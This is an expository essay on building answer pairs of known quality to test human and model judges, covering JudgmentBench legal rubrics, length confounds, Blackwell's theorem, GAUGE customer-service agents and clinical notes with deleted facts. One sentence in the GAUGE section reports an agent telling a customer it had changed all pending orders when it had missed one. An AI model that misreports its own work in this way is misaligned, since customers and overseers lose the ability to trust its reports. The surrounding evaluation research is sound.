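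The choice is reasonable for that purpose. Label errors that are independent of the lawyers' mistakes shrink the gap between the two methods but don't reverse it. They multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the order error rate, so with e = 0.15 a true gap of 18 points would appear as about 12.6.

The choice makes the pairs much less convenient for testing a judge. An agreement rate of 67% can mean that the differences are real but subtle, or that the intended order is often wrong. The pairs with 90% agreement might have had more reliable labels. With a sample of 100, the rate is also uncertain by about nine points either way. In the main experiment, which used a different prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the higher-level answer in only 59.9% of comparisons.

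Russell Yang, who presented *JudgmentBench* in a talk in June 2026, said that before the experiment a partner at a large law firm had looked at the differences between the quality levels and found them plausible given what he sees in his own work. This is some evidence that the answers are realistic, but it doesn't show how often an answer written to be excellent is no better than one written to a lower level.

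### Comparing answers and scoring them

In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. When the team ranked the answers by rubric score instead, counting ties as half, the figure was 54.2%. Both figures are paired accuracies averaged over tasks, and the difference of 12.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, while rubric scores took 4.7.

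The rubrics did poorly mainly because most criteria did not distinguish the levels. About three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons between answers were ties. An excellent answer earned more points than an intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, a small advantage that other variation in the scores can easily hide.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores have a different problem, which concerns the intended order itself. The average points it awarded rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones. But its deductions for faults also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. By this count, the excellent answers contain more of what the rubric rewards and more of what it penalises. A longer answer has more room for both. If the deductions are fair, neither text is worse outright in many of these pairs, and the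 order depends on how much a reader minds the faults.

| Judge | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The table gives paired accuracies for the lawyers and for five of the eight models tested. All eight models recovered the order better by comparison than by rubric. Every judge used the same 30 rubrics, so this result doesn't show that rubrics in general are poor instruments. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how to grade open-ended legal answers, objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also argues for keeping rubrics as the default in legal exams, because a candidate can contest the verdict on each criterion, whereas a bare preference gives no reasons.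 *JudgmentBench* likewise accepts that rubrics may remain useful for showing why one answer is better than another.

### Why the rank correlation is so much higher

The most quoted results of *JudgmentBench* are not these percentages but two rank correlations, 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics. To get the first, the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons on a task. It assigns each level a strength θ so that

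P(level A beats level B) = exp(θ_A) / [exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)].

The team then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the three strengths and the intended order, and averaged it over the 30 tasks. With three levels and no ties, the correlation on a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A perfect order gives 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5. For rubrics, the team used the average score at each level instead of the strengths.

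A correlation of 0.908 therefore describes the combined judgment of many lawyers. Each pair of levels on each task had 17 comparisons on average. If each lawyer is right with probability 0.669, independently of the others, the majority of 17 is right with probability 0.93. The fitted strengths put good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%. So a correlation this high is expected even when individual lawyers are wrong about a third of the time.

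In his talk on *JudgmentBench*, Yang said that even annotators who are right only 51% of the time would drive the correlation to 1 as their number grows. A majority vote of such annotators would need nearly 6,800 independent judgements on a pair to be right 95% of the time. The correlation is therefore of little use for deciding whether to trust one lawyer, or one run of a model, with one pair.

Pooling does not help the rubrics in the same way. The pooled rubric scores ordered the three pairs of levels correctly in 60%, 53% and 57% of tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The average of many rubric scores converges on what the criteria reward, and if they don't reward what the prompt varied, adding more scores only makes the wrong order more certain.

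### How often the excellent answer is not better

The lawyers disagreed with the intended order in 33.1% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements are the lawyers' mistakes, and in others the lawyer was right and the label wrong. The formula for wrong labels given earlier yields the possible combinations. If the lawyers' true accuracy is a, then

e = (a − 0.669) / (2a − 1).

If the lawyers are right 66.9% of the time, every label is correct and the order error rate is zero. The implied error rate rises to about 16% if the lawyers are right 75% of the time, about 26% at 85%, and a third at 100%.

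Repeated verdicts on the same pair would help to narrow this range, because lawyers should consistently disagree with the intended order if it is really reversed. But with 50 answers per level, no two lawyers compared the same two texts. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected of independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time. There is thus no sign that the order is reliably reversed on whole tasks, but this comparison cannot show whether it is reversed for individual pairs. This uncertainty does not arise when the order comes from several experts' rankings of the answers, as in the legal benchmark that Guha (2026) introduces.

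The results by seniority cast some doubt on the labels. Lawyers with up to seven years of practice chose the higher-level answer about 74% of the time. The figure was around 68% for those with eight to 15 years, 64% for those with 16 to 19, and 56% for the seven lawyers with 20 or more. If experience improves judgement, the lawyers best able to recognise good legal work agreed with the labels least often. Perhaps senior partners value a short memo that gets to the point, and the prompt's standard of excellence suits junior associates better. But the groups are small, and senior lawyers may have taken less care. In the talk, Yang attributed a similar trend in the rank correlations to the number of judgements each lawyer made, but these percentages don't depend on that number in the same way.

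### Turning the lengths round

The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the cue-only baseline, which always picks the longer answer, scores 32 points above the lawyers' accuracy. This happened even though the prompts were nearly identical. Asking for more depth, completeness and nuance in effect asks for more text, even when the prompt also demands concision.

The lawyers were not just picking the longer text, since that would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, and they matched it in 66.9%. Comparisons that took less than the median time agreed with the intended order in 64.9% of cases, and slower ones in 70.8%. This also suggests that the lawyers were not using length as a shortcut, because if the faster judgements had relied most on length, they should have agreed more often.

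Length may still have influenced many of the lawyers' choices, and statistical control cannot easily separate length from quality level when the higher-level answer is almost always longer. *JudgmentBench* therefore had the model rewrite the lower-level answer to be longer than the excellent one, and lawyers from the original study judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of the pairs with inverted lengths, compared with 70.3% of the matching original pairs.

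The excellent answers should have won about 70.3% of the inverted pairs if length had no influence, and 29.7% if length were the only influence. Their observed win rate lies between the two, somewhat closer to 29.7%.

To divide the effect, let p be the chance that a lawyer prefers the excellent answer. With no difference between the answers, p is 0.5. Let Q be what the higher level adds to p apart from length, and let L be what being longer adds. Suppose also that being shorter subtracts exactly as much as being longer adds. Then

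p = 0.5 + Q ± L,

with a plus sign for the original pairs and a minus sign for the inverted ones. This gives two equations:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Adding the two equations gives 1.140 = 1 + 2Q, so Q is 7.0 percentage points. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.266 = 2L, so L is 13.3 points. Length is associated with about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers originally beat chance.

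Treating the 300 original and 300 repeated verdicts as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 9.5 to 17.2 points for L and 3.2 to 10.8 for Q. The same lawyers gave both sets of verdicts, so the errors in the two percentages are probably related. A lawyer who strongly favours the excellent style will tend to raise both, so the interval for Q in particular is too narrow.

### What the split assumes

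Two measurements cannot test a model with two unknowns, because some values of Q and L will always fit them. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the inversion changed only length, which is probably false. As the team acknowledges, rewriting an answer and selecting it for length can alter its quality, and a longer legal answer may contain more analysis.

Suppose the extra words included useful analysis and reduced the excellent answers' advantage, apart from length, by six points. The split would wrongly attribute half of that change to length. The true L would be 10.3 points and the true Q in the original pairs 10.0, about equal. If the extra words were padding that made the lower-level answers six points worse, the error would be in the opposite direction, with a true L of 16.3 and a true Q of 4.0.

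The results are even consistent with no preference for length. The excellent answers would then have had a real advantage of 20.3 points in the original pairs and a real disadvantage of 6.3 points in the inverted ones, because the rewritten answers had become better than the excellent ones. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the two percentages don't rule it out. It would also be a problem for the construction, because it would mean that the "intermediate" answers were worse mostly because they were short.

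The size of the length gap did not predict which answer the lawyers preferred, which casts further doubt on a length bias. If lawyers rewarded length as such, an answer twice as long as its rival should win more often than one that is slightly longer. The lawyers may have noticed only which answer was longer, or they may have responded to something that tends to come with extra length, such as an additional argument or a fuller table. The gaps may also have been too similar in size to reveal a trend. L is therefore best understood as the effect of whatever changed when the team reversed the lengths, since the evidence does not show that length itself was the cause. The team makes the same reservation, noting that good legal work often considers edge cases and details that take up space.

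Pairs of equal length would be a more direct test. If the split is right, lawyers should prefer the excellent answer in about 57% of them, and about 400 judgements would usually be enough to distinguish that from chance. An experimenter would have to make the pairs without cutting analysis from one answer or padding the other, which is difficult because completeness is part of what "excellent" means.

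These doubts are hardest to dismiss for the strongest model judges. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. It may be a better judge of legal work than they are, but it may also give more weight to length, or recognise how a closely related model writes when told to be excellent. Any of the three would raise its score on the original pairs, so its lead over the lawyers cannot be attributed to expertise until it has also judged inverted pairs.

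### Style markers and mixed quality

*JudgmentBench* warns that, besides differences in length, the prompts may have produced other stylistic markers of quality level, which a reader could detect without engaging with the substance. In June, Yang had suggested testing whether a simple classifier could separate the levels by surface features, and it clearly could by length. The *JudgmentBench* team later ran a related test, using a program to predict the judges' preferences from word count, sentence length, word length, two readability scores and the numbers of headings and list items. On tasks it had not seen, the program's AUROC was 0.67 for the lawyers' preferences, 0.57 for GPT-5.4's and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini's, where 0.5 is chance.

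GPT-5.4-mini's preferences were the easiest to predict from surface features such as length and headings, yet it recovered the intended order better than the larger GPT-5.4. Its pooled rankings also correlated more strongly with the lawyers' (0.611 against 0.375). Anyone choosing between the two models by either measure would pick the one whose verdicts are easier to predict from surface features. That doesn't prove the judge used those features, but the ranking of the two judges could easily be misleading here.

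The team considers its use of prompts to vary quality its most important limitation, partly because all six dimensions rose and fell together. Nagl raises the same objection. Real legal work is more often mixed, such as a brief that analyses the problem deeply but misquotes the contract, or a memo that is thorough but hard to follow. A reader who judges by overall impression has an easier task when all aspects of quality rise and fall together. A rubric that scores each aspect separately might do better on mixed cases.

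A later experiment partly addresses this. The team counted intermediate as 1, good as 2 and excellent as 3, and had answers written to every combination of levels across the six dimensions that averages 1.5 or 2.5. GPT-5.4 then judged 1,500 pairs. It chose the answer with the higher average in 58% of direct comparisons and 45% of rubric comparisons. This 13-point gap between the two methods was about three points smaller than the gap for neighbouring levels in the original design, with an interval from nine points smaller to three points larger. The team found no clear change in the gap, and rightly does not conclude that it stayed the same.

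The experiment used one model judge, so it doesn't show whether lawyers would also favour comparison on mixed work. In many of these pairs, the intended order also depends on how the criteria are weighted. One answer can have the higher average but only intermediate precision, while the other is excellent in precision and intermediate in almost everything else. A lawyer who needs the exact wording of a contract clause may have good reason to prefer the answer with the lower average.

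## Authors given less information or fewer steps

An experimenter can also give two authors the same instructions but withhold a document from one of them or limit that author to a few steps. Both authors then try to do good work, and they can be the same model, as in *JudgmentBench*. This method assumes that the author with more information or more steps does better work, or at least no worse. A theorem supports this assumption for information, under conditions that real authors often fail to meet.

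### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved the theorem, which compares two sources of information about an unknown fact, in 1951 and extended it in 1953. One source is a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce it from the other, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing anything further about the fact. A forgetful colleague's account of a report is a garbling of the report. A folder with a document removed is likewise a garbling of the full folder, because removing the document takes no knowledge of the fact.

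Let θ be the unknown fact, and let P(s|θ) be the probability that the fuller source gives the signal s. The other source gives the signal t with probability Q(t|θ). It is a garbling if

Q(t|θ) = Σₛ K(t|s) P(s|θ),

where K(t|s), the chance of turning s into t, does not depend on θ. Now suppose a person with prior beliefs p(θ) must choose an action a, whose utility is u(a, θ). The value of the fuller source to that person is

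V(P) = Σₛ maxₐ Σ_θ p(θ) P(s|θ) u(a, θ).

*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains that calculating V(P), the value of an information source P, means choosing the best action for each signal and weighting the result by how often the signal occurs. By Blackwell's theorem, V(P) ≥ V(Q) for every prior and every utility function if and only if Q is a garbling of P.

A person who has s can garble it privately and then do whatever the holder of t would have done, so the fuller source is at least as useful. The converse is harder to prove. If Q is not a garbling of P, then Q is strictly better for some prior and some task. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof. The theorem therefore applies when an experimenter takes a document away from one author, but not when two authors get different documents, even if one document looks much richer, because the other will be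 more useful for some tasks.

For a numerical example, suppose the measurement in the two scientists' study is equally likely to work or to fail. A plan is good if it uses the measurement when it works, or a costlier substitute when it doesn't. One scientist has the pilot report, whose conclusion is right 90% of the time. The other has only the account of a colleague, who misremembers that conclusion a quarter of the time. The account is right if the report is right and the colleague remembers it, or if the report is wrong and the colleague misremembers it:

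0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

Both scientists do best by following the information they have, so the better-informed one writes a good plan 90% of the time and the other 70% of the time.

### Averages and ideal use

Although the averages differ by 20 percentage points, 75% of the pairs are ties, with both plans good in 67.5% and both bad in 7.5%. The better-informed scientist has the better plan in 22.5% of pairs and the worse one in 2.5%. The order error rate, which counts ties as failures, is 77.5%, and a perfect judge would have a paired accuracy of only 60%.

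The rate falls quickly when the withheld material affects many parts of the text. If a plan rests on ten independent decisions like this one, the better-informed scientist gets more of them right in about 86% of pairs, the two tie in 11%, and the order is reversed in 3%. Withholding a long report that bears on most of the task is therefore better than withholding a single fact, unless the judge will be asked about that fact.

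The other condition is harder to meet. In the wording of *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), a Bayesian decision maker "can achieve weakly higher expected utility" with the fuller source. "Weakly" allows for no improvement at all, and "can achieve" depends on using the information ideally. Suppose the scientists have good reason to think beforehand that the measurement works with probability 0.95. The pilot report is still right 90% of the time, whether or not the measurement works. When it concludes that the measurement failed, the probability of a real failure is

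(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

An ideal author would keep the measurement anyway and be right 95% of the time, as would an author who had never seen the report. But an author who follows the report's recommendation is right only 90% of the time. When this author is paired with the one who never saw the report, the less-informed author has the better plan in 9.5% of pairs and the worse plan in 4.5%. The intended order is now reversed about twice as often as it holds, although the author who saw the report had strictly more information and made an understandable mistake.

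### Answers written with and without the document

Some teams have used this construction to make training data. In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions about Wikipedia articles twice, once with the relevant passage in its prompt and once from memory. They always labelled the answer written with the passage as the preferred one, and trained the model on these pairs by DPO. GPT-3.5 wrote the 5,780 questions, and the models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and two versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion).

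The two answers in each pair differ in more than access to the passage. With the passage, the model wrote one answer by taking the most likely word at each step. Without it, the model wrote ten answers with random sampling, and Yeo and colleagues chose as the rejected answer the one that a separate classifier scored as most contradictory to the preferred answer. This probably makes the order more reliable, but part of any difference in quality comes from the sampling and selection.

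When the model had the passage, its prompt included an instruction not to mention that a document existed, because a phrase such as "according to the document" would have revealed which answer was better. The same precaution would be just as useful in pairs for testing judges.

Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the intended order does not hold in every pair, so they discarded questions on which the ten answers from memory mostly agreed with the answer written with the passage. At the standard threshold, this filter and a minor consistency check left 4,172 pairs for the 1.1B model, 2,379 for the 7B model and 2,234 for the 13B model. For the two larger models, removing the passage made no clear difference on about 60% of the questions, presumably because the models had learned the facts in training. The strictest threshold left only 946 pairs for the 13B model, or 16% of the number before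 filtering. Stronger models already know more of the information an experimenter tries to withhold, so this method works best with documents that no model can have seen, such as a client's own files.

A contradiction between two answers also doesn't establish which one is right. One pair the filter kept was about the song from a Fiona Apple album that won a Grammy in 2021. The model named "Shameika" with the passage and "Criminal" from memory. The filter removed a pair about how critics received the film *After Earth*. From memory, the model answered that reviews were mixed, which Yeo and colleagues call acceptable. But the passage says critics panned the film, so the answer written with the passage is more accurate and the intended order arguably held. The filter discards small errors along with true ties, and tests of judges often need small errors.

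Yeo and colleagues assumed that seeing the passage makes answers more truthful, and they say their experiments confirm this. Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which the model never saw the passage. The model wrote ten answers from memory, and the researchers used the one most consistent with the others as the preferred answer and the least consistent one as the rejected answer. GPT-4, given the source document, then compared each trained model with the same model before DPO on up to 200 new questions. It judged each comparison twice, and a disagreement counted as a tie.

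| Model | Wins, pairs made with passage | Losses, pairs made with passage | Wins, pairs made without | Losses, pairs made without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 54.0% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| 7B | 40.4% | 9.9% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| 13B | 36.9% | 12.0% | 27.5% | 28.5% |

The passage clearly made the pairs better for training, since pairs made without it did not improve the 13B model. But GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to new questions, not the two answers in each training pair. As in Geng and colleagues' example of the two teachers, a student can improve by learning from pairs even if most of them are in the wrong order. The result therefore supports the claim that the passage helps on average, but provides no estimate of the order error rate. The experiment also changed how the preferred answer was chosen, so the passage may not account for the whole difference. It would have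 been cheap to test the order directly by having GPT-4 compare the two answers in a few hundred training pairs with the passage in view.

*RPO* (2025), a later method for models that search for documents before answering, drops the assumption that the answer written with less information is worse. It still has the model answer each question with and without the retrieved text, but it checks both answers against a known correct one before deciding which to prefer. One set of pairs contains questions that the model got wrong from memory and right with the text. Another contains questions that it got right from memory and wrong with the text, so the less-informed answer is the better one. Checking each pair removes this source of label errors, but it requires an answer key, which open-ended work lacks.

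### When knowing more makes a reply worse

Retrieved text can mislead an author when it is wrong or irrelevant, but an author can also misuse information that is true and relevant. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref* with facts about a user's tastes, like those that chat assistants now store between conversations. Each of their 1,227 cases combines one lasting preference and one request with two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them.

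In one case, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In the first version, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user's preference is the same in both, but an ideal author would set it aside when the dish is shared.

Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, received the preference in a list of 16 stored facts and wrote a reply for each situation. Depending on the model, they applied the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of cases, and both replies suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3%. These percentages exclude the 6% to 18% of cases in which a reply hedged by offering one option for each possibility.

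Lu and colleagues also had six of the models reply without the list of stored facts. They scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how closely it followed the preference, whether or not the model had seen it. With the list, the average score rose by 67 to 72 points in situations where the preference fitted, and by 56 to 68 points where it didn't. If both kinds of situation were equally common, the extra information would help with this aspect of the reply only slightly more often than it hurt. In real use, a stored preference probably fits more often than that, so withholding it may well produce the worse reply on average. But an experimenter who always labels the reply written without it as the worse one will make many systematic errors, mostly in situations where the preference doesn't fit.

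A model that picks the right text as a judge may still fail to write it as an author. When Lu and colleagues had the models choose from four ready-made replies instead of writing their own, seven of the eight picked suitable ones for both situations in 54% to 66% of cases. Even when a model had picked correctly, it applied the preference in both of its own replies 72% to 92% of the time. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended a plain drip coffee, but in its own reply it advised the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop.

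The offered replies also allow a fairer count of gains and losses, because the options are the same with and without the list. With the list, five models chose the preference-following reply 39 to 46 points more often where it was right, and 13 to 21 points more often where it was wrong. Here the list helped much more than it hurt, as Blackwell's theorem would suggest, but it still hurt in a substantial minority of cases.

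Irrelevant facts harmed the models' choices less than the preference did. When Lu and colleagues cut the list from 16 facts to the five most closely related, most models picked suitable replies for both situations about as often as before. GPT-6 Astra improved from 57.9% to 62.5%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 55.2% to 53.1%. Filling the list with 15 facts from unrelated areas also had small effects, some good and some bad. These lists are shorter than the files a lawyer or scientist might give a model, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect from very long inputs. A more explicit warning that a preference can be true but not apply reduced GPT-6 Astra's use of it in both replies from 71% to 54%, but four other models changed much less, and two of them got slightly worse.

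Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the written replies, and nobody checked its scores against human readers. Two people checked 200 of the cases, but they judged the situations and the ready-made replies, and Lu and colleagues had already revised 107 of those cases. The exact percentages for written replies are therefore less certain than their precision suggests, but a scoring error is unlikely to explain such a large fall in the scores when the models had no list.

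The label on such a pair also depends on what the judge knows. A reader who doesn't know that the bowl is shared may reasonably prefer the hottest dish on the menu. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built more than 20,000 examples around this problem in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Each request comes with two replies and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which reply is better. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context is a school nutrition project, which calls for nutritional facts, while a competing criterion rewards attention to the food industry. Without a context, neither reply is better. An experimenter who withholds information from an author must therefore describe the task fully enough for the judge to see why that information matters. Otherwise the experimenter's order may seem arbitrary to the judge even if it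 is correct. Reviewers of plans and design documents may lack information themselves, which is a separate problem.

### An agent with too few steps

An experimenter can restrict what an author does as well as what it knows. An agent that may take 50 steps can do everything that an agent limited to six can do, because it can stop after six, so an ideal agent never does worse with a larger allowance. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar argument about information, a form of Blackwell's theorem in which every strategy that is possible with a garbled source is also possible with the fuller one. Real agents may waste the extra steps, so the order needs checking here too.

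Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), of Amazon, made such a check in *GAUGE*. They wanted to know whether a company can rely on a model judge to choose between versions of a customer service agent. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent in 12 configurations, all with the same prompt and tools. Three configurations changed only the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, and kept it low. Five had higher temperatures or mild limits on output length. Four had severe limits, such as six steps per conversation or 96 tokens per output. The token limit can cut off a message or a database command halfway through. They labelled these groups good, medium and degraded in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the customers, and each configuration handled 60 conversations about retail orders or flights.

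The tasks come from the benchmark τ²-bench, where a program tests success by checking whether the database ends in the right state, for example whether the agent changed the order that the customer wanted changed. For airline tasks, the test uses no language model. For retail tasks, a model also scores some of the agent's statements, but this changed the result in only 4.5% of the conversations it applied to. The test is therefore almost entirely independent of how well the conversation reads.

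The success rates confirmed the main part of the intended order. The degraded configurations succeeded in 5% of conversations on average, and the other eight in 65%. But the rates did not clearly separate the good configurations from the medium ones. They ranged from 63% to 68% in the good group and from 62% to 68% in the medium group, and a rate based on 60 conversations has a standard error of about six percentage points. An experimenter who trusted the labels would have counted the 15 pairings of a good with a medium configuration as tests of the judge, although the two groups may differ very little.

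The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. One model judge read the full record, including the agent's commands to the database, and was told to assess whether the agent followed policy and solved the problem. Another played an ordinary shopper and saw only the visible conversation. Three people, who also saw only the visible conversation, rated a sample of about a dozen conversations per configuration.

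| Configuration | Success rate | Judge with full record | Simulated shopper | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight good and medium | 0.62–0.68 | 4.07–4.50 | 4.32–4.87 | 3.24–4.67 |
| 96 tokens per output | 0.20 | 2.27 | 3.68 | 2.94 |
| Six steps | 0.00 | 2.70 | 4.87 | 4.64 |
| 48 tokens, high temperature, stop at first error | 0.00 | 1.65 | 3.85 | 2.69 |
| 72 tokens and 12 steps | 0.02 | 2.38 | 4.05 | 3.12 |

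The judge with the full record gave all four degraded configurations lower average ratings than all eight others, so its paired accuracy is 100% over the 32 possible pairs. Paired accuracy is 78% for people's average ratings and 77% for the simulated shopper's. All of their errors involve the agent with six steps. It never completed a task, yet only one of the eight better configurations got a higher average rating from people.

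The people's ratings partly reflect what they were asked and what they could see. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and they could not see whether the agent had changed the database. They gave low ratings to agents whose messages broke off, which any reader would notice, but the agent with six steps wrote complete and helpful messages until its conversation ended too early. A correct intended order is of little use for testing judges who can't see what makes the text worse or aren't asked about it.

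### Seeing the cut without judging the work

A judge given the full record can use how the conversation ended as a shortcut. Bodhwani and colleagues tested a rule that scores a conversation only by whether it ended normally. Across the 12 configurations, the rule's rank correlation with the success rate was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the judge. The difference means little, because the judge separated the degraded configurations from the rest perfectly and made errors only in the order within each group. But since the rule did at least as well as the judge, the judge's perfect separation is no evidence that it can assess customer service.

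Length was a much weaker cue. Success correlated with the length and cost of the agent's work at between 0.17 and 0.34, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 configurations. Checking only whether longer conversations were better would have missed the surface cues in these pairs.

Bodhwani and colleagues also tested 25 agents without severe limits, based on models from six companies. Of these agents' 1,485 failed conversations, 96.5% ended normally. In one, the agent told a customer that it had changed all the pending T-shirt orders, but it had missed one. Human raters gave that conversation 5.5 out of 7, and the judge with the full record gave it 7. On these agents, the correlation for the rule about endings fell to 0.51, while the judge's was 0.94. This shows that the judge can use more than the ending, which results from the degraded agents could not have shown.

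Even that correlation depends on large differences in success rate. The judge preferred the less successful agent in under 1% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten points, but in 31% of closer pairs. Some of the disagreements in the closer pairs may come from errors in the success rates, which have standard errors of three or four points for most agents. The degraded configurations are about 60 points below the others, so they are easy to tell apart.

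The 60-point gap is also an average, so the better agent won't always do better in a given pair of conversations. If the better agent succeeds 65% of the time and the degraded agent 5%, and their results are independent, only the better agent succeeds in 62% of pairs. Both succeed or both fail in 36%, and only the degraded agent succeeds in about 2%. A perfect judge of success would have a paired accuracy of 80%. Because the automatic test labels every conversation, an experimenter can improve on this by keeping only pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed.

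With such a test, the severe limits are unnecessary. The eight better configurations failed in about a third of their conversations, so an experimenter could pair a success and a failure by the same agent on the same task and require both conversations to end normally. The order on task success would then have independent support, and a judge could no longer infer it from how the conversations ended. For a research plan without a success test, the nearest equivalent is a narrow factual check on each text, such as whether the author who never saw the pilot report relied on the measurement that failed. If both authors avoided that measurement, the pair should not count as a test of whether the judge can spot the mistake.

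## Clinical notes with one fact removed

Deleting a fact from a finished text gives an experimenter closer control than withholding a document from the writer, because the rest of the text stays the same. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used deletion to test whether model judges notice when a clinical note lacks something important. AI scribes now listen to consultations and draft notes of this kind for doctors. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

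The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output. One of the judges they tested comes from Composo's product, and they designed the main method they recommend. The company therefore benefits if ordinary judges fail and that method works. But Composo's judge also did badly, and the researchers released the pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts.

### Building the pairs

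Public collections of practice consultations include notes by clinicians, but these make poor clean versions for a pair because they already contain many faults. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of them with their transcripts, and it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. The audit was strict and the British notes are brief by design, which raises the count of missing facts. Even so, a researcher who deleted one fact from such a note would be comparing a text with about eleven faults to one with about ten.

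The team therefore built each pair in five steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note should contain, with a quotation for each. Three more model calls check that the transcript supports the facts, that they matter clinically, and that none rests on outside information.
2. A model compares the clinician's note with the transcript and the list, and corrects every material discrepancy with as few edits as possible. The repaired note is the clean twin.
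3. One model finds every place where the note states the chosen fact, and a model from another family checks the result.
4. A program deletes the fact, either everywhere or only from the place that states it most fully.
5. A panel of two models from different families checks the damaged note. For a complete removal, the fact must be gone, every deleted passage must have stated it, all other facts must remain, and the note must still read naturally. A third vote settles disagreements.

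To test the first step, the team wrote its own consultations and listed the facts in each. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts from the transcripts alone. The second step was less successful, since 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check. The remaining faults hardly affect the order within a pair, because both versions share them. They matter more when a judge flags a clean note on its own, because the flag may be correct.

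### Why a fact is hard to delete

Clinical notes often repeat facts. A patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin may appear in the history and again in the plan, where it explains the choice of another drug. Of the 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues found in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. The share was 52% among critical facts that a scribe could plausibly get wrong.

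Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the panel's checks. In 29 attempts some of the fact survived, in 28 the note no longer read naturally, in 18 another fact was also lost, and in 15 a deleted passage hadn't stated the fact. Some attempts failed in several ways. Some failures came from targets that combined several facts, such as a patient's "past surgical and medical history", which left no definite set of passages to delete.

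In about 23% of the attempted removals, the fact was still in the note, so a label calling it missing would have been false. In 22%, the removal left broken text that a judge could have noticed without knowing what the note used to say. The team discarded both kinds of failure. Anyone who deletes a decision from a plan or design document needs to check for the same two problems.

Removing only the main statement was easier, and 114 of 151 attempts passed. In these pairs, a trace of the fact survives as either a *fragment* or a *restatement*. For example, the note has a fragment if the history no longer mentions clindamycin but still records "a reaction to an antibiotic", and a restatement if the plan still says to avoid clindamycin because of the allergy. After pairs from an earlier build were added, the evaluation set contained 293 omissions: 150 complete removals, 86 with a fragment and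 57 with a restatement. It also contained 202 commissions, in which a note gained a false statement or had a true one altered.

### Agreeing on what matters

A missing allergy is worse than a missing remark about the weather, so the team also graded the importance of each fact. To measure whether two graders agreed, it used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that chance would produce. Let pₒ be the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each gave out grades at random in their usual proportions. Then

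κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two models from the same family first graded 171 details without written guidance. They agreed on 66%, but kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have given about 59% agreement. One model was also consistently more severe. Of the 52 details that the other graded as supporting, it graded 37 as critical.

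The team then wrote a rubric in which a fact is *critical* if an error about it could change what the next clinician does or create a safety risk, *supporting* if the error would only weaken the record, and *peripheral* if it would have no plausible clinical consequence. With this rubric, two models from different families agreed on about 87% of 683 details, where chance would give about 60% (kappa 0.662). Comparing this kappa with the earlier one doesn't isolate the rubric's effect, because the models and the details also changed. In a closer repeat of the first comparison, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for much of the improvement, but not all.

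The models could agree with each other and still both grade too severely. With the rubric, one model called 64% of the details critical, up from 51%. A clinician who had no other part in the study applied the rubric to 12 errors from the team's companion audit of real notes. Nine of her grades matched and three differed by one level.

### Is the shorter note worse?

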